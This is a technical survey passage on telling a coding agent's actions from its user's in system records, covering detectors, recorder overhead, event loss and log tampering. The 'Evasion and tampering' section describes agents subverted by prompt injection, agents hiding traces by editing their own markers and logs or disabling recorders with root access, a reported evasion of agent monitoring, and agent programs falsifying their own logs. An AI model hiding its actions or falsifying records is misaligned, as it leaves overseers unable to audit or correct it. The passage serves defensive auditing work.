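The DARPA recordings came from staged exercises. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors with their published settings, including Kairos and Orthrus, on data from two security services at a large technology company. One service had about 5,000 Windows users and the other about 10,000 Linux users.

They first staged an attack in a Windows sandbox and another in a Linux one, and varied where the harmless training data came from. The averages across the five detectors were:

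| Training data | Test | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The same Windows sandbox | Windows sandbox | 86.7% |
| A real user's Windows computer | Windows sandbox | 59.9% |
| The Linux sandbox | Windows sandbox | 48.6% |
| The same Linux sandbox | Linux sandbox | 50.6% |
| The Windows sandbox | Linux sandbox | 64.2% |

Guessing would give 50%. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the falls of about 27 and 38 percentage points in the first three rows. But in the last two rows, training on the other system improved the average. The researchers suggest that the Windows data was more varied, so the detectors learned more from it about harmless behaviour.

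Two real attacks were harder to detect. One installed hidden mining software on cloud servers, and the five detectors averaged an AUC of 61%. The other stole information from a computer that the attacker had entered before anyone installed a detector, and the average was 57%. Nodlink, a detector that relies heavily on the text of commands, scored above 92% on both attacks, while the remaining four averaged 53% on the first and 48% on the second. Nodlink still wrongly flagged about 39,800 processes in the one-day mining test.

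A third test used a computer that was not under attack but whose normal activity kept changing. Three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of what they examined. In one case, the flagged activity was a user downloading many images during an online meeting, which had never happened in the training data. About half the false alarms from two of the detectors came from activity that appeared only rarely in the training data, such as a Windows process that ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information.

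The study is limited because its data comes from one company, which hasn't released it, and because the researchers labelled events by the names of known malicious files and programs. But its conditions are the most similar to those on a developer's laptop of any of these evaluations, and its detection results were the weakest.

### Unusual activity and the agent's activity

Even a detector that worked perfectly would answer a different question from "who did it?". Consider some ordinary work on the developer's laptop:

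| | Familiar on this laptop | New on this laptop |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Runs the usual tests | Installs a new compiler |
| **Agent** | Runs the usual tests | Writes and runs a one-off script |

A detector of unusual activity would tend to flag both items in the right-hand column and neither in the left. It would probably not flag event A or event B, because deleting a file with rm is routine.

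Looking for malicious activity wouldn't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's either. A prompt injection might cause an agent to send a secret file to a stranger, and a dishonest employee might send the same file by hand. An alarm could correctly flag both as attacks without showing who carried them out.

Agents also change what counts as normal activity. If a company trains a detector before its developers start using agents, much of the agents' work will look unusual at first. Alarms might serve as a rough sign of an agent, though anything new that people did would also trigger them. If the training data already includes agents, their work becomes part of the normal pattern, as the information thief's activity did in the study by Xiao and colleagues. The pattern will shift again whenever the agent gets a new model or the developer starts a new project.

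When a detector flags harmless behavior because it is new, the usual remedy is to retrain the detector on that behavior. After Cheng and colleagues retrained Kairos on one day's false alarms, the two false alarms on a later day disappeared. Retraining a detector on an agent's harmless work would similarly stop it from flagging that work, which would help in catching intruders but make it harder to tell the agent's actions from the user's.

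An engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) went further and called it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, since both increasingly use the same devices and channels. The engineer advised monitoring agents as if they were people. That may be a good way to catch harmful behaviour, but it is too early to give up on attribution, because process ancestry still separates events A and B.

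*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on agents that employees run without approval, recommends combining behaviour with identity. A program that connects to a model service might only be a chat window, and one that opens shells might be a build tool, but a program that does both is probably an agent. This is a better use of behaviour because it helps find agent programs missing from the list used in an ancestry check.

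A neural network like the one in Kairos could also learn to predict "agent" or "person" directly, since it encodes what each process has done and what started it. It would need correctly labeled examples to learn from.

### How often a verdict is right

Suppose somebody had such a classifier and knew its error rates. The chance that a given verdict is right would still depend on how common the thing it looks for is. For a detector that catches a share *d* of its targets and wrongly flags a share *f* of everything else, if targets make up a share *s* of all events, the share of alarms that are right is:

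*ds* / (*ds* + *f*(1 − *s*))

If 10 events in a million are malicious, an attack detector that catches 95% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would catch 9.5 attack events on average and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms would be right. For half of its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless event in 105,000.

Ten in a million is a harsh but plausible assumption. In the DARPA recordings that Cheng and colleagues used, between 30 and about 1,600 events in a million belonged to an attack, and the organisers had arranged for attacks to take place during those recordings.

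Telling an agent from a person is much easier in this respect, because an agent in regular use may account for a large part of what happens on a laptop. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of the agent's events and wrongly assigns 5% of the developer's events to the agent:

| Agent's share of events | "Agent" verdicts that are right | "Person" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 99.7% |
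| 30% | 89% | 98% |
| 70% | 98% | 89% |

When the agent's share of activity is 30%, about 89% of the "agent" verdicts are right. That would be useful for estimating how much of a project's activity came from the agent, but it falls short of the 95% needed in the earlier example of a false accusation.

The 89% is also an average over all events, and disputes rarely concern typical events. Most of an agent's activity might be reading source files and running tests. If the agent carried out 30% of all events but only 5% of deletions outside the project folder, the first row of the table would apply to a disputed deletion there, and an "agent" verdict would be correct about half the time. The classifier's error rates could also be higher for deletions than for other events.

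Agreeing verdicts may add less evidence than they seem to. If two "agent" verdicts were independent, the chance that both events were the agent's would seem to rise from 89% to over 99%. But one script may have produced both events, and a classifier that misjudged the script would get both wrong. A 5% error rate can therefore come from scattered mistakes or from attributing a whole afternoon of the developer's work to the agent.

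If a machine's logs don't separate the agent's actions from the user's, an investigator would have to estimate the agent's share, perhaps from a period when the agent ran under its own account. A recorded link from the agent program to rm 302 is better evidence than any of these percentages, because it concerns that particular deletion and doesn't depend on how often the agent deletes files.

### Missing test data

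No public dataset appears to record a person and an agent working on the same computer and label which of them did what. Without one, the error rates in the table above are assumptions, and nobody can say how well any of the methods would do on activity that mixes the two.

The existing datasets each cover part of what is needed. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reviews the standard datasets for host intrusion detection, including DARPA's, and finds that none contains context from an agent, though they do provide attack labels and plenty of system events.

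By contrast, collections of agent sessions show what people asked for and what the agents requested, but they don't record what the developer typed in another window or every process that a tool call started. The *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) contains logs of a security agent's messages, tool calls and results. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes 6,000 coding sessions from volunteers, with more than 63,000 prompts and 355,000 tool calls.

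*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* also observes that agent records are easy to produce but laborious to label. Other models judged whether the actions in the set of 6,000 sessions were secure, because judging them by hand would have taken too long. Labelling who acted could take less work than labelling what was dangerous. Researchers could run the agent under its own account, use the account number as the label, and remove that number from the data before testing a method. They would also have to remove indirect clues, such as the agent's home folder, or a method could score well by recognising those.

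This would label events A and B correctly, but some events have no single right answer. In event C, the agent's account might own the scheduled job while the developer's edit caused the damage. The answer key would need to name both parties for such events and to include cases where the correct answer is "unknown". Otherwise, a method that always picked one party could outscore one that abstained when it should.

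## The cost of recording: slowdown, storage and missed events

A record can show who deleted a file only if the recorder was running at the time and kept the event. A developer may switch off a recorder that slows down every build, and a company may delete logs that fill its disks. A recorder that can't keep up with a busy computer also loses events, regardless of their importance.

### From a system call to a stored record

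eAudit, the recorder by Sekar and colleagues, shows where the different costs arise:

| Step | Main cost |
|---|---|
| An eBPF program copies the details of a system call as it starts or ends | Slows the program that made the call |
| The record waits in a small buffer belonging to one processor core | A few kilobytes of memory |
| A batch of records moves to a larger buffer that all cores share | Time, 16 MB of memory, and lost events if the buffer is full |
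| The kernel wakes a logging program, which writes the batch to disk | Processor time and storage |
| An investigator searches the stored records | Time to answer a query |

On a 12-core computer, moving data to the shared buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the logging program took about 2.9. A recorder that did both for every system call could handle roughly 270,000 calls a second, but a busy computer can make millions. eAudit moves records in batches of 100 and wakes the logging program once every eight batches. This reduces the average time per call to 0.8/100 + 2.9/800, or about 0.01 microseconds.

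The slowdown also depends heavily on what the recorded program is doing. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of attaching an eBPF program to a system call. Processor time rose by 0.8% to 1.7% when a server accepted network connections, by 1.2% to 1.3% when a script started processes, and by 8.1% to 9.1% when a program created files. The choice of method made far less difference than the workload. Each test recorded only one kind of event, so a full recorder would use more processor time.

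### Comparing the agent tools

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks with and without AgentSight. Bao and colleagues ran similar tasks with AgentLoupe, and measured AgentSight again on the same machine:

| Slowdown | Understanding a repository | Writing code | Compiling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | 3.4% | 4.9% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
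| AgentLoupe | 4.5% | 8.0% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| AgentLoupe without passing labels on | 1.7% | 3.1% | −0.1% | 1.6% |

Wong and Chen report slowdowns of 409%, 85% and 62% on three workloads with ExecWeave's portable collector. These tests don't show that ExecWeave's slowdown is more than 20 times AgentSight's.

The main reason is that an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, and a recorder adds almost nothing to the wait. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds, with 95 spent waiting and five spent on local work. A recorder that slows the local work by 62% adds 3.1 seconds, so the task takes 3.1% longer, which is about AgentSight's average. Wong and Chen's workloads wrote files, read them back, computed checksums and started child processes as fast as they could, with no model to wait for.

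The shortest of these workloads took only 0.09 seconds without the collector, so most of its 409% slowdown probably comes from the collector starting and stopping. That doesn't explain all of the slowdown, because going from 4,000 rounds of file work to 20,000 added 2.8 seconds without the collector and 4.3 seconds with it, about 52% more.

AgentSight and AgentLoupe record events in the kernel, whereas ExecWeave's portable collector repeatedly lists processes and connections and watches for changed files, so that it can run on Windows and macOS as well as Linux. Sampling like this normally takes less work than recording every call, but this collector's overhead is high relative to what it captures. Wong and Chen themselves say that the overhead can't be described as generally low.

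Compilation is the most useful agent task for comparing recorders because it involves little waiting for the model. Passing labels added 1.8 seconds to it, compared with nearly five seconds for each of the other tasks. But those 1.8 seconds were 7.9% of the running time, a larger share than in any other task, so Bao and colleagues' statement that compilation minimises the overhead of passing labels is true only in absolute terms.

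Small differences between these figures mean little. Recording can't make a compiler faster, so the −0.1% must be noise. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times and Bao and colleagues ran each five times, and the model may take a different number of steps on each run. The two measurements of AgentSight have the same average but differ by 2.4 percentage points on writing code.

Memory is a smaller concern on a modern laptop. AgentLoupe sets aside 64 MiB for captured model traffic, and ExecWeave's runs peaked at 62 to 104 MiB, including the workload. The language model that AgentSight uses to interpret its traces may be a bigger expense, although it hardly affects these timings because it runs in the background.

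### Short commands that sampling misses

Wong and Chen also measured how often the portable collector noticed a process before it exited. If a process lives for *ℓ* milliseconds and the collector looks every *Δ* milliseconds, the chance of catching it should be about *ℓ*/*Δ*, up to a maximum of 1. The measurements roughly follow this rule:

| Process lifetime | Time between samples | *ℓ*/*Δ* | Caught in 30 runs |
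|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 18 (60%) |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0 |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 72% | 17 (57%) |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 21 (70%) |
| 262 ms | 500 ms | 52% | 13 (43%) |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 30 (100%) |

The collector did worse than the rule predicts at the shortest intervals, perhaps because a busy computer delays some samples. A command such as rm would usually belong in the first two rows. The shortest interval that ExecWeave allows is 20 milliseconds.

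These rates can go into the earlier calculation for ExecWeave's rule of linking a command only when exactly one process fits, again with a look-alike running during 20% of the searches. Out of 1,000 commands that the agent ran:

| Chance of catching a process | Linked correctly | Linked to the wrong process | Unknown | Share of links that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0% |
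| 60% (sampling every 20 ms) | 528 | 48 | 424 | 8% |
| 3% (sampling every 500 ms) | 30 | 6 | 964 | 16% |

Slow sampling mainly produces unknowns, which don't harm anyone's reputation. But it also makes the few remaining links less trustworthy, and neither sampling rate reaches the 95% certainty required for an accusation in the earlier example.

A missed process can also break an ancestry check. Suppose the agent program starts a shell that runs one command and exits, and the collector records the command but not the shell. The command's record then lists a parent process number that matches no recorded process, and the check should return "unknown". An investigator who assumed that the unidentified shell belonged to the developer would wrongly blame the developer for the agent's command.

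### Events lost under load

A recorder that captures every system call has no gaps between samples, but it can lose events that arrive faster than it can record them. Sekar and colleagues tested this on a single core with a benchmark that imitates a mail server's file activity. CamFlow lost about 66% of the events they counted, and ProvBPF, a similar system that uses a modified form of eBPF, lost about 98%. CamFlow captured everything only when they slowed the benchmark about 16-fold. The standard Linux audit system lost nothing, but only because it slowed the benchmark about eightfold by itself.

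On multi-core workloads, the popular monitoring tool sysdig lost more than 95% of events in the worst case. eAudit lost none in any test, including one that made 17 million system calls a second. These results come from eAudit's developers, who ran CamFlow and ProvBPF inside a virtual machine but not the other tools. Most of the benchmarks also put a much heavier load on the system than a developer's normal work does. sysdig lost almost no events when the researchers compiled the Linux kernel, which takes more computing than file access.

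A recorder's overhead looks lower when it loses events. With the benchmarks at full speed, CamFlow's overhead appeared to be 39% and 50%. When the researchers slowed the benchmarks until CamFlow lost less than 10% of events, its logging program used 3.6 to 5.8 times as much processor time as the benchmarks did. Slowdown figures therefore mean little unless event loss is also reported, and neither Zheng and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues report how many events their tools dropped. Houssel and colleagues reviewed 13 provenance systems and capture tools and concluded that most can't guarantee the integrity and availability of the events they capture.

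A larger buffer helps with a short burst of events but not with sustained overload. A 16 MB buffer holds nearly a million eAudit records, which average 17 bytes, or about 90,000 sysdig records, which average 175 bytes. If a million more events arrive each second than the logging program can remove, the buffer fills in about one second with eAudit and about a tenth of a second with sysdig.

Mao, Ujcich and Ma (2025), in *No Provenance Left Behind*, address the cause by changing how Linux shares out processor time. Their scheduler, Venus, learns when to give the recorder more time and when to slow programs that produce events too quickly. Venus had no observed losses in settings where other schedulers lost 39% to 98% of events, though the paper doesn't claim to guarantee this. In one demonstration, scanning the /usr folder with five threads made sysdig miss nearly everything. An agent searching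 a large codebase could create a similar load even if nobody meant to hide anything.

Another remedy uses extra hardware. In DPUaudit, a 2025 design, a separate data-processing unit collects events from the computer. The design slowed applications by 2.1% on average. It may suit a data centre, but most laptops have no such unit.

A recorder that drops events under load will probably lose more of the agent's activity than the developer's. A developer typing commands produces few events, whereas an agent may start a build, a test suite and several searches within a minute. The record could therefore be missing a good part of the agent's work even if it preserves the developer's well.

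Event C shows the danger of missed events. If the recorder drops the agent's write to cleanup.sh during a busy minute but keeps the developer's small edit half an hour later, the graph will wrongly show the developer as the script's only author, even though every edge in it is correct.

A recorder can reduce this risk by logging how many events it dropped and when. An investigator could then see that an event missing from the log at that time may still have happened. Similarly, AgentLoupe marks a captured message in model traffic as incomplete if part of it is missing.

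### Six months of records for one laptop

Storage matters because people often discover a problem late. Li and colleagues cite an average of 188 days for how long advanced attackers stay inside an organisation unnoticed. A rough estimate for one developer's laptop over six months needs three assumptions:

- The developer and the agent together make as many recorded system calls each working day as four compilations of the Linux kernel, or 108 million.
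- Six months contain 130 working days, and the laptop is idle otherwise.
- The records take up as much space per call as in Sekar and colleagues' test with the kernel.

| Recorder | Per day | Six months | Six months, compressed with gzip |
|---|---|---|---|
| eAudit | 2.4 GB | 315 GB | 93 GB |
| sysdig | 20 GB | 2.6 TB | 322 GB |

Li and colleagues write that one machine can easily produce more than 1 GB of data a day, which would come to at least 130 GB over the same period. The first assumption matters most, because eAudit's compressed logs would grow to about 389 GB if the agent kept up the same rate day and night for all 182 days.

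The format matters nearly as much. In a three-minute run of the mail-server benchmark, sysdig wrote 9 GB of text, the Linux audit system 26 GB and CamFlow 41 GB. CamFlow's standard text format is wordy, and Pasquier et al. report that their colleagues compressed such graphs to 8% of their original size.

Saving the exact text of each request to the model would show what text the model had received before the agent acted, and it would take little storage. If the agent sends 500 requests each working day and each contains 200 kB of text, six months of requests take up 13 GB. They should compress well, since each request repeats much of the one before. Keeping a copy of every version of every file would take much more space, though a project's version-control history may already hold some of those versions.

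Searching the records takes time too. Pasquier and colleagues note that query time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. In Wong and Chen's test, ExecWeave added 50,000 events to a graph in 0.58 seconds, or about 86,000 a second. At that rate, building a graph from one day of the laptop's records would take 21 minutes, and six months would take 45 hours. These estimates are probably too low, because the test graph had only about 10,000 nodes. An investigator tracing a recent deletion with a good index could skip most of the log, but if the trace led to a script from four months ago, the search would have to go back that far.

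### What log reduction discards

Compression with a tool such as gzip keeps every event, but the investigator has to unpack the log before searching it. Log reduction deletes events, which saves space and search time. Whether this is safe depends on which questions the investigator could have answered with the deleted events.

| What the method removes | Measured reduction | Could it affect attribution? |
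|---|---|---|
| Repeats of an event that come directly after it | 60% to 90% | Yes, if the question is which tool call acted |
| Identical network events within a fixed time window | 50% to 60% | Yes, in event D |
| Operations on temporary files that only one process used | 93% to 97% in the best case | Rarely |
| Events that add no new path to the graph | About half, and up to 77% | Not which process acted, but possibly when |
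| Activity that looks harmless | Varies widely | Yes, in events A and B |

The first two rows come from *ProHunter* (2026), which applied both methods to DARPA recordings. If the agent writes to config.json in three consecutive tool calls, the first method may keep only the first write. The log would still link config.json to the agent program, but the recorded time would match the wrong tool call for the second and third writes.

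The second method could cause a worse error. Suppose the developer loads a page in the browser, and seconds later the agent's click sends a deletion request to the same website. A recorder that doesn't store the content of network traffic may write two entries that differ only in their times. Merging them leaves one entry, with the time of the developer's page load.

A method called LogGC deletes operations on temporary files from the log. *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021) reports that it removed 92.89% of the log on client computers and 97.35% on servers. Sekar and colleagues note that LogGC works well with BEEP's division of programs into units but has only a modest effect without it. Deleting these operations can't break a path between two other objects, but it could hide from a developer that an agent program had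 created a file and then deleted it.

Methods that preserve paths are the safest for attribution. The survey gives 77% as the best saving for one of them, while Sekar and colleagues put the typical saving at about half. A later method from their group cut the data by a further factor of about four. Both keep enough events for backward tracing to reach the same objects. But a path to the agent program doesn't identify the prompt, and these methods delete repeated events whose times might have identified it.

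Removing activity that looks harmless is the worst choice here. Sekar and colleagues warn that it can discard part of an attack by mistake. It would probably also delete events A and B, because running rm is routine.

Recording less in the first place has similar drawbacks. In Pasquier and colleagues' test, limiting CamFlow to selected activity cut its output by only 20%. Recording only the agent and its descendants would cut output much more on a laptop but, like AgentSight, it would miss event A and the scheduled run in event C.

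A better compromise might be to keep some kinds of event longer than others. Calls that open, read, write and close files or connections far outnumber the rest. A company could keep process starts, file openings, deletions and renames for six months, and delete individual reads and writes after a few weeks. The older records would still distinguish event A from event B and link the script in event C to the job that ran it. They would no longer show when each of the model's replies arrived, or the browser's request in event D, because both travel over connections that were already open.

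## Evasion and tampering

A busy recorder loses events by accident, but an agent, its user or an intruder may also deliberately make the record false or incomplete. How far an investigator can trust an attribution therefore depends on who could have written, changed or prevented the records behind it.

### What an attribution takes for granted

Naming the agent or the person from system records rests on five assumptions:

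- **Intact recorder.** Nobody has altered the kernel or the recording software, or switched the recorder off.
- **Complete capture.** The recorder catches every event that matters.
- **Unbroken links.** The records connect each process to its parent and each file to whatever wrote it.
- **Truthful markers.** The agent's processes carry its marker, and no other processes do.
- **Unchanged storage.** Nobody has edited the records since the recorder wrote them.

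Research on detectors often assumes most of this. *APT-MCL* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers can't compromise the kernel or the audit module, and that the module can capture any malicious activity. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) observes that work on provenance graphs treats the underlying logs as fully trustworthy. It cites reports that 72% of incident response specialists had come across tampered logs.

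Cui and colleagues make assumptions that suit an agent better. They trust the kernel, eBPF and the privileged program that loads their recorder, but not the agent's software, which may misbehave after a prompt injection. They also assume that a compromised agent hasn't gained kernel-level privileges. This last assumption is doubtful on a laptop where the developer lets the agent use sudo, because a program with root privileges can usually stop a recorder or edit its files.

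Every method needs an intact recorder and unchanged storage. The other needs differ:

| Method | What else it depends on | Likely error if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Process ancestry | Complete capture of process starts, unbroken links | "Unknown", or a wrong guess about the missing parent |
| Environment markers | Truthful markers | Either party blamed for the other's action |
| Separate accounts | Each party using only its own account | Either party blamed for the other's action |
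| Matching replies to processes | A true report of the tool call, capture of the right process | A link to the wrong process |
| Labels on files and processes | Recognition of model traffic, capture of every handoff | A missing label, or a label from the wrong interaction |

### Four kinds of agent

The assumptions hold to different degrees depending on how the agent behaves:

| Assumption | Cooperative | Careless | Subverted by injected text | Trying to hide |
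|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact recorder | Yes | Usually | Usually | Only if the agent lacks root's rights |
| Complete capture | Except under load | Except under load | Except under load | Doubtful |
| Unbroken links | Mostly | Less often | Mostly | Doubtful |
| Truthful markers | Yes | Sometimes missing | Usually | No |
| Unchanged storage | Yes | Usually | Usually | Only for copies out of its reach |

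A cooperative agent marks its processes, reports its tool calls and does not alter the records. Its actions are then easy to tell from the user's, and any remaining errors are accidental.

A careless agent can do unintended damage, such as deleting old logs when asked to free disk space. Its own record may also be incomplete. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified coding agent, SWE-agent, which accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. The refused calls never ran, so no actions on the computer were missing from the record, but an investigator could not have used it to learn everything the model had tried to do.

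Prompt injection changes the model's output but not necessarily the agent program. An unchanged program still starts commands as its own child processes and sets its markers, so an investigator can correctly identify the agent as the executor. The investigator is more likely to go wrong afterwards by assuming that the user asked for the action.

If the injected text also tells the agent to cover its tracks, the agent belongs in the last column. An agent that tries to hide controls its own markers, session files and reports, so a lack of agent traces in them is not evidence that a person acted. Steele described the marker check in the cloud log as best-effort for this reason. The kernel's records remain useful if the agent lacks root privileges. If it has them, an investigator can rely only on what the recorder had already stored elsewhere.

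Monitoring the agent's behaviour doesn't remove the problem. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that it had found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. Lv and colleagues note that attackers also use covert techniques to make malicious programs harder to distinguish from harmless ones.

### Making someone else's action look like the agent's

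Once a company accepts that agents sometimes delete the wrong files, users can more easily blame the agent for files they deleted themselves. A security team may also blame the agent for damage done by malware, then change the agent's settings and leave the malware in place.

When the developer and the agent share an account, the developer can write almost anything the agent program can, including the agent's markers and session log. So can malware running under that account. These records are therefore weak evidence in a dispute where the account's owner is a suspect, though they are good evidence when nobody has a motive to falsify them.

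A separate account helps distinguish an agent's actions from its user's only if nobody else uses it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm's agent keeps a signed log. The log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account, so the account name alone doesn't establish that the agent sent it. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable" until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent the email.

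False blame can also arise without deceit. In the false uniqueness that Wong and Chen found, a look-alike was the only process left to match.

One defence against false markers is to look for a tool call that could have led to the action. If a deletion carries a session's marker, that session should contain such a call, and the model provider's own records should contain the reply that requested it. The call need not mention the deleted file, since it may have run a script that chose the file. But if the session made no tool calls around that time, the marker is probably false.

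This check doesn't help when a person tells the agent to delete the file, because all the records are true. Only the prompt shows that the person was involved, and malware that can send the agent prompts could make them look like the developer's.

### Putting the records out of reach

The easiest defence is to run the agent under an account without root privileges and have the kernel record its actions. An agent can usually edit its own session log, but it needs root privileges to edit the audit log. BackTracker's recorder could run outside the virtual machine it monitored, which protects it even from an intruder who controls that machine's kernel. In both cases the agent doesn't write the record, though the recorder may still miss something.

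Sending each record to another machine protects it from whatever happens later on the laptop. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) explain in *HARDLOG* that waiting for every record to reach safe storage slows the computer too much, so existing systems protect records in batches, often tens of seconds later. If an agent runs one command a second and the recorder sends a batch every 30 seconds, the records of up to 30 commands may exist only on the laptop. Their system, *HardLog*, adds a separate audit device and handles records according to how critical each event is.

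A copy of the record on another machine shows what the recorder had written by the time the copy arrived. If the laptop's version of those entries later differs, someone or something changed it. The copy doesn't show that the original entries were accurate.

Records must also survive long enough to leave. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, studied what happens when one process produces so many events that a shared recorder drops those of other processes. Under such a load, sysdig lost up to 90% of events. Their own recorder, NoDrop, reserves resources for each thread:

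1. The kernel puts each thread's events in a buffer that belongs to that thread.
2. When the buffer is full, the thread has to stop its own work.
3. Code that NoDrop has placed in the program's memory empties the buffer, using that thread's share of processor time.
4. The thread continues.

NoDrop processes each program's records inside that program, so a busy agent would slow itself down instead of pushing out the record of the developer's rm 301. In the tests, NoDrop recorded every event, and applications ran 6.58% slower on average than on unmodified Linux. Its guarantee covers little beyond overload. Jiang and colleagues assume that the kernel part is secure, that storage is safe, and that other tools would raise an alarm if someone tried to disable the part inside each program. The last assumption deserves some caution with an agent, because that part would run inside the agent's own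 program.

### A hash chain, worked through

In a hash chain, each log entry has a hash, or fingerprint, that also covers the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes every later hash. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta, who used it to time-stamp documents.

A toy version shows how it works. To get an entry's fingerprint, multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the entry's number, its process number and its parent's process number, and keep the last three digits. Start from 0. Suppose shell 2 is process 220 and the agent program is process 160:

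| Entry | Event | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shell 2 starts rm 301 (event A) | 7 × 0 + 1 + 301 + 220 = 522 | 522 |
| 2 | The agent program starts rm 302 (event B) | 7 × 522 + 2 + 302 + 160 = 4,118 | 118 |
| 3 | The agent program starts git, process 303 | 7 × 118 + 3 + 303 + 160 = 1,292 | 292 |

Suppose someone changes the parent in entry 2 from 160 to 220 to make event B look like the developer's. The entry's fingerprint should then be 178, but the file still has 118. If they also change the fingerprint to 178, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose fingerprint should now be 712.

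Someone who controls the whole file can recalculate everything from entry 2 onwards, and the result is a consistent chain. To catch that, a witness outside the laptop has to have noted two things beforehand: the number of entries (three) and the last fingerprint (292). The witness can't catch errors that were there from the start:

| What happened | Fingerprints in the file | Consistent chain? | Agrees with the witness? |
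|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changed entry 2 | 522, 118, 292 | No | Yes, but the chain is already broken |
| Someone changed entry 2 and recalculated the rest | 522, 178, 712 | Yes | No, the last fingerprint differs |
| Someone deleted entry 2 and recalculated the rest | 522, 119 | Yes | No, an entry is missing |
| The recorder wrote the wrong parent originally | 522, 178, 712 | Yes | Yes |
| The recorder never wrote entry 2 | 522, 119 | Yes | Yes |

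A hash chain with a witness can show that somebody altered the log later, but not that the entries were true when written or that every event was recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which builds such a log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Anyone could find another entry that gives the same three digits, so real systems use much stronger fingerprints. *aiAuthZ* (2026) computes a 256-bit SHA-256 hash from the previous hash, the entry's number and the entry's contents. The hash covers a digest of the sensitive contents, so a company can erase old contents for privacy and still verify the chain.

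How often a system stores its latest log fingerprint with the outside witness also matters. If it does so every hour, an intruder could rewrite up to an hour of entries unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests that a high-risk system could store a fingerprint after every privileged action.

It also matters who runs the witness. Brian Kuan's halo-record, an open-source logger for agents, uses the same two numbers. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, points out that a witness the operator runs proves nothing to the operator's customer. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same objection to append-only logs in general. On a work laptop, the employer may run both the recorder and the witness, so a developer accused of deleting files would have good reason to ask for a witness the employer doesn't control.

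### Custos: a signing key that root can't reach

Signing the log helps only if an intruder can't get the signing key. Custos, the system by Paccagnella and colleagues, keeps the key in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the processor shields even from the operating system:

1. When someone installs Custos, the enclave creates a key for signing and publishes a second key for checking the signatures.
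2. For each new log event, the enclave updates a running hash. It doesn't sign anything yet, which keeps this step fast.
3. Another machine sends an audit request. The enclave signs the hash of all events since the last request and starts a new block.
4. The other machine checks the signature against the events it receives and keeps a copy. If the check fails or no answer arrives in time, it alerts the administrator.

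A hardware counter increases each time the logger starts, so an intruder who restarts it from an older saved state causes an error. The enclave can process more than a million events a second, compared with at most 1,266 for an earlier logger built on the same hardware. Four of five application benchmarks ran less than 2% slower than with ordinary audit logging, and the fifth, which used every processor core, ran 6.4% slower.

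The machines audit each other at random, so no single log server holds the only copy. Suppose intruders control 50 of the other 100 machines and Custos keeps four copies of each block. If the audits arrive in random order, the chance that all four copies go to the intruders' machines is:

(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) ≈ 5.9%

In a test on 100 machines, the researchers replayed an attack in which the intruder gained root privileges and immediately erased the logs. The next audit detected the erasure three seconds later. Other machines already had copies of the log records, except those from the last two seconds before the intruder gained root privileges, which included the records of how the intruder had gained them.

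Custos proves that certain events reached the enclave and that nobody has changed them since. It can't guarantee the accuracy of events logged after an intruder takes full control of the machine, because the intruder then decides what the enclave receives. It also can't distinguish a crash from an attack. This limitation is manageable on servers, but a laptop goes offline whenever its owner closes the lid, which would probably cause many false alerts.

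### Comparing independent records

Protecting a log from tampering does not ensure that the program writing it records events accurately. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by making a coding agent's program falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs, the program left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the program's own hash-chain check. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

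The proposed remedy is a second logger, outside the agent program, that records the agent's traffic with the model, the processes it starts and the files it changes. When the two logs are compared, an entry found only in the second log is something the agent's log omitted, and an entry found only in the agent's log was invented or rewritten. This comparison found every falsehood in the 28 falsified logs.

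For a harder test, the researchers fixed all the rules in advance and used logs from a model they hadn't used before. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for inventions raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. In an earlier test, the rules flagged 37 of 115 untouched logs when the researchers allowed only the exceptions they had named beforehand. They had to add more exceptions to reduce this to one. The comparison still did far better than reading the log alone. A majority of human readers recognised only 37% of altered logs, and the most reliable AI reader recognised 49%.

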